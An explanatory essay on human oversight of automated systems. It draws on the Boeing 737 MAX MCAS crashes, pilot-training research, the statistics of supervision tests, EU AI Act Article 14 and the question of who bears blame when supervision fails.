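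The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor reading showed too high an angle of attack. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

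Boeing knew that MCAS might act when it should not. It assumed that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the controls getting heavier or the nose dropping, and would correct this at once. If the movements continued, it expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure they had already memorised for that failure, which was to cut power to the stabiliser's motor with two switches and trim the aircraft by hand. Boeing therefore classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

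Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots responded when the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it. But it did not simulate the false sensor reading that could trigger MCAS, so the pilots saw none of the other warnings that such a reading would cause.

The assumption about how quickly pilots would react was also weak. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains that the FAA, the American aviation regulator, assumes in its guidance that pilots will recognise and deal with a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. An international review found no studies to support the guidance on reaction times. In simulator sessions in 2012, one Boeing pilot, working with a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic. A Boeing engineer then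 asked whether the company should assume that some pilots would not recognise the failure quickly enough.

This result mattered because a failure that takes pilots ten seconds to counter can count as catastrophic and require specific design safeguards, as Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains. Boeing settled on a pilot response time of four seconds. It mentioned the ten-second response in six internal documents but found no record of sharing them with the FAA.

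With only two pilots tested, one of them slow, the true share of slow pilots could statistically be anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent. The result was still a good reason to test more pilots before relying on the four-second figure. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and its language about Boeing is harsh, but this result comes from Boeing's own records.

### What three crews faced

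On the Lion Air flight before the first crash, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight. The two pilots' displays showed different airspeeds and altitudes. MCAS pushed the nose down several times before the crew noticed the automatic movement and the captain switched off the stabiliser's motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off for good. The crew flew on with manual trim and landed safely.

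A different crew flew the same aircraft on 29 October 2018 and encountered the same fault. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few pushes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced a sensor error of about 59 degrees. After MCAS pushed the nose down twice, they discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as Boeing had expected crews to do. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. They tried to trim by hand, but the force of the air made the wheel hard to turn. The flight data suggest that they then restored power to the trim motor. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

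None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not considered how the combined warnings might affect pilots. The Ethiopian crew's experience shows that pilots can start the right procedure too late for it to work. A test that ends when the pilot reaches for the correct switch would not detect this.

Pilots served as the backup for MCAS, software they had never heard of because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. After the first crash, a Boeing official told a pilots' union that the software and a trained pilot were both "part of the system".

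In November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to handle the fault, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software. In an analysis the following month, the FAA assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. By then, two crews had encountered the fault and one had crashed. If the assumption were correct, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts would be about 2 per cent.

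Even with that assumption, the analysis predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life if Boeing did not correct the software. If ten pilots in 100 failed instead of one, the same calculation would predict more than 150. The predicted number of crashes therefore depended largely on a pilot failure rate that nobody had measured.

### What investigators recommended and regulators changed

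In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The most important was that manufacturers should consider every alert and indication that could accompany a failure before assuming that pilots will respond correctly. The NTSB wanted this to apply to other airliners too, and it asked the FAA to develop proper methods of checking such assumptions. It also wanted displays that show pilots which action is most urgent when several alerts occur together.

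The FAA lifted its grounding order for the 737 MAX in November 2020. Boeing had to redesign MCAS and provide a working alert for when the two sensors disagreed, which had previously been an optional purchase, according to Aviation Today (2020). AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020) reports that the FAA also had to approve each American airline's revised pilot training. The European regulator, EASA, said its own package of software, wiring, training and manuals was complete only with all four parts.

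Changing the way regulators judge pilots' behaviour took longer. A slide presentation by the FAA (2021) describes a new legal requirement for realistic assumptions about pilots' response times and a project to review the research on them. The manufacturers' association GAMA has since published a method for predicting crew errors and another for choosing representative pilots for certification tests, both listed in GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*. The second method addresses a weakness in Boeing's sessions, since a company test pilot may differ a good deal from a tired airline pilot.

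### Practising the unexpected

Operators who always rehearse a fault in the same way may handle it less well when it occurs unexpectedly. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that they regularly practised. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. They had learned the responses but had less practice in recognising when to use them.

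Landman and colleagues tested a remedy in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018). Two groups of ten pilots practised handling problems with an aircraft's controls in a simulator. One group faced varied, unpredictable problems, and the other faced predictable ones. The first group then did better when a new problem surprised them.

This is encouraging, but the groups were small. If five of ten pilots coped after ordinary training and nine of ten after varied training, a standard statistical test would give a p-value of about 0.14, so even a gap that large could easily be due to chance. Such experiments also usually test people soon after training, while a real emergency may come years later.

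Landman and colleagues compared 12 pilots who had learned the COOL checklist, a routine for managing startle, with 12 who had not. They found that such a routine can distract people from more urgent work. Operators should therefore practise any such routine both in situations where it helps and in situations where stopping to think would be a mistake.

At the resin plant, a trainer could use the same high-temperature alarm for a worn pump, a stuck valve, excess feed and a bad thermometer, in a different order for each operator. Some sessions should contain no fault. Otherwise operators learn to expect a fault in every session, which prepares them poorly for a plant where faults are rare.

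### Designing a test that supervision can fail

Training aims to improve operators, while a test measures whether they are good enough. The testers should write down beforehand what counts as failure. For the resin plant, failure might mean not making the reactor safe within eight minutes of the pump breaking down.

They then choose faults that the operators have not been told about. Some should be silent, such as a thermometer stuck at 80 °C or an AI aid that leaves out a warning. The simulator must also reproduce every alarm and misleading reading that each fault would cause, which Boeing's sessions did not. People who did not design the system should choose at least some of the faults, because designers are likely to pick those they have already planned for.

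Operators should have their usual work to do during these sessions. A plant operator might be taking phone calls and running a second unit when a pump fails. In some sessions, the fault should follow an hour or more in which nothing happens, because people check least during long quiet periods. Operators should agree in advance to be tested without being told when the tests will happen or what will go wrong.

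Each operator should also have a session in which the machine works correctly but something harmless looks odd, such as a brief spike on one sensor. This tests whether operators override the machine when they shouldn't. Without it, an operator who stopped the feed at every strange reading would get a perfect score. Half the operators should have this session first and half second, so that the order does not bias the results.

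The table shows invented results for 100 operators.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Noticed the fault within eight minutes | 95 of 100 |
| Named the correct cause | 70 of 100 |
| Made the reactor safe within eight minutes | 91 of 100 |
| Median time to make it safe | 3 minutes |
| Stopped the feed in the session without a fault | 18 of 100 |

Nine operators failed, although the median time looks comfortable. Allowing for chance, the true failure rate could be as high as about 15 per cent. The testers should therefore report how long the slowest operators took and how many never finished. At least 21 people made the reactor safe without naming the right cause, which was possible because stopping the feed is the right response to several faults. Poor diagnosis would be more worrying if each fault needed a different action.

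The wrongful overrides may be the most expensive result. Suppose the plant has one real fault and 100 harmless oddities in every 1,000 shifts. Operators would then needlessly spoil 18 batches for each real fault. If an uncorrected fault does damage worth nine batches, as in the earlier override example, supervision would save only about eight. Supervision could still be worthwhile if the fault might injure someone, but the plant would have good reason to improve its displays.

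### Why 59 people

Suppose that each operator independently has a probability p of failing the test. The chance that n operators all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, the testers need a run of successes that would happen less than 5 per cent of the time if the rate were 5 per cent or more. They therefore need

0.95ⁿ < 0.05.

The left side is 0.051 with 58 operators and 0.048 with 59, so 59 first-time trials without a failure are enough. There is also a 95 per cent chance that the slowest of the 59 operators takes at least as long as 95 per cent of all operators would. Designers who want to allow enough time for 95 per cent of operators can therefore use the slowest time as a cautious estimate.

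A test that allows no failures also rejects many good teams. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, all 59 operators will succeed only about 55 per cent of the time. Allowing one failure among 93 operators gives the same confidence, and such a team would pass about 76 per cent of the time. But the testers must choose the rule beforehand. If they start with 59 operators and add 34 more only after seeing one failure, a team with a 5 per cent failure rate has a 7.5 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent.

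The 59 trials need 59 people, because a given fault can surprise someone only once. Afterwards they know that it can happen, what it looks like and what to do. Even in driving studies where people expected to take over, they did so about a second faster the second time. Ten operators who each face the same fault six times provide ten first-time trials and 50 easier repeats. Operators also have to keep the fault secret from colleagues who haven't taken the test yet. A crew that works together counts as one trial.

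A plant with 12 operators cannot test 59. If all 12 succeed, the plant can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 22 per cent. It could combine its results with those of similar plants, or test each operator on several different faults. Testing several faults measures overall performance across them, which may hide a fault that nearly everyone misses. Results from the same operator are also not fully independent.

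Testing people becomes impractical when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would require testing 2,995 operators without a failure. A claim that a human supervisor makes a dangerous system that reliable is almost certainly not based on a test, and the system needs automatic protection as well.

Software makes large tests easier. In a study of permission requests, Anthropic planted one dangerous command per person, which gave 1,053 first-time trials. A company could test its own staff the same way with harmless imitations of dangerous commands, as long as another control stops the imitations from taking effect.

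### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems that sort emergency calls, screen job applicants or act as safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity. Aircraft and cars come under separate safety laws, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

The company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

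- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other bodily features, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give the people overseeing them the necessary training, authority and support.

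These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments move that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 does not specify what share of faults an overseer must catch or how to measure it. Gaube and colleagues note that its requirements are hard to turn into test criteria. A provider might cite a stop button and a training course on automation bias as evidence of compliance, although Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training does not prevent that bias. A hospital or power company buying such a system should ask for the results of a test like the one above, regardless of when the law applies.

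### A checklist from 2026

Gaube and colleagues wrote their 2026 framework partly in response to Article 14. The framework lists three conditions for successful monitoring and two for successful intervention. The table applies them to the original 737 MAX and adds a way to test each one.

| Condition | Original 737 MAX | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| The right information is available | Most aircraft had no working alert for sensor disagreement | Inject the fault and list every signal the operator gets |
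| The operator can detect it | The stick shaker and other alerts competed for attention | Time how long people take to notice, with all alarms running |
| The operator interprets it correctly | The manuals did not mention MCAS | Ask for the suspected cause |
| The operator is able to act | Pilots had authority and switches, but no practice with this fault | Record the first action and any wrongful override |
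| The intervention works in the situation | The trim wheel could be too hard to turn | Begin the procedure late and see whether it still succeeds |

Applying the checklist in hindsight reveals serious problems with the aircraft. But in 2016, Boeing could have answered "yes" to all five questions in good faith, because its engineers believed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser. The checklist helps people ask the right questions, but they need experiments to answer them.

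The framework also covers people who are not watching in real time. In its systemic layer, engineers look for patterns across many cases, and its compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties. At Lion Air, the captain of the flight before the crash told an engineer that the airspeeds and altitudes disagreed, yet the aircraft flew again with the same fault, a failure that better supervision in the cockpit would not have corrected.

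Gaube and colleagues applied their template to written examples from hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, filling it in showed that two overseers might each expect the other to handle a problem, which suggests that the exercise is worthwhile. But the researchers completed the examples themselves and did not measure whether the template made any system safer.

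A fairer trial would use assessors who do not know the systems' histories. They could use the template to assess 20 older systems, half of which later had a serious failure of supervision, and predict which ones failed. If they did no better than assessors without the template, the template would be useful mainly for keeping records.

To judge oversight by how much harm it prevents, as the framework does, evaluators need to compare the same system with and without the supervisor. In Anthropic's study, for example, people stopped only six commands that the automatic classifier missed, so their refusal rate alone would have greatly overstated how much safety they added.

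### Who should take the blame

When supervision fails, the operator is often the easiest person to blame. In a 2019 paper quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone". She argues that the human in a complex automated system may absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system malfunctions, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

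The aftermath of the Lion Air crash fits this description. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says FAA officials who briefed its leaders in February 2019 focused on the pilots' mistakes and called the accident a "one-off". The second crash followed less than a month later. Blaming the crew was unfair if they could not reasonably have been expected to cope, and it made fixing the faulty software seem less urgent.

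Someone must still answer for the harm. If operators could always blame the system, they would have less reason to be careful, and some do ignore clear warnings or switch off protections. Responsibility can also be divided among a software supplier, its customer and many managers, so that victims have nobody to hold to account. These are good reasons to name a responsible person, but it should be someone with the power to prevent the harm. If the harm came from an untested assumption about pilots, the people who approved the design should be responsible.

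The five conditions in the table are a reasonable standard for blaming an operator. Blame is fair if the operator had the information, training, authority and time needed to act, and still did not. If 57 of 59 similar operators handled the same fault in a test, an investigator has good reason to ask what the one in the accident did differently. If 30 of them failed, the company knew before the accident that its supervision did not work. Companies should keep these test results, including the failures, and give them to whoever investigates.
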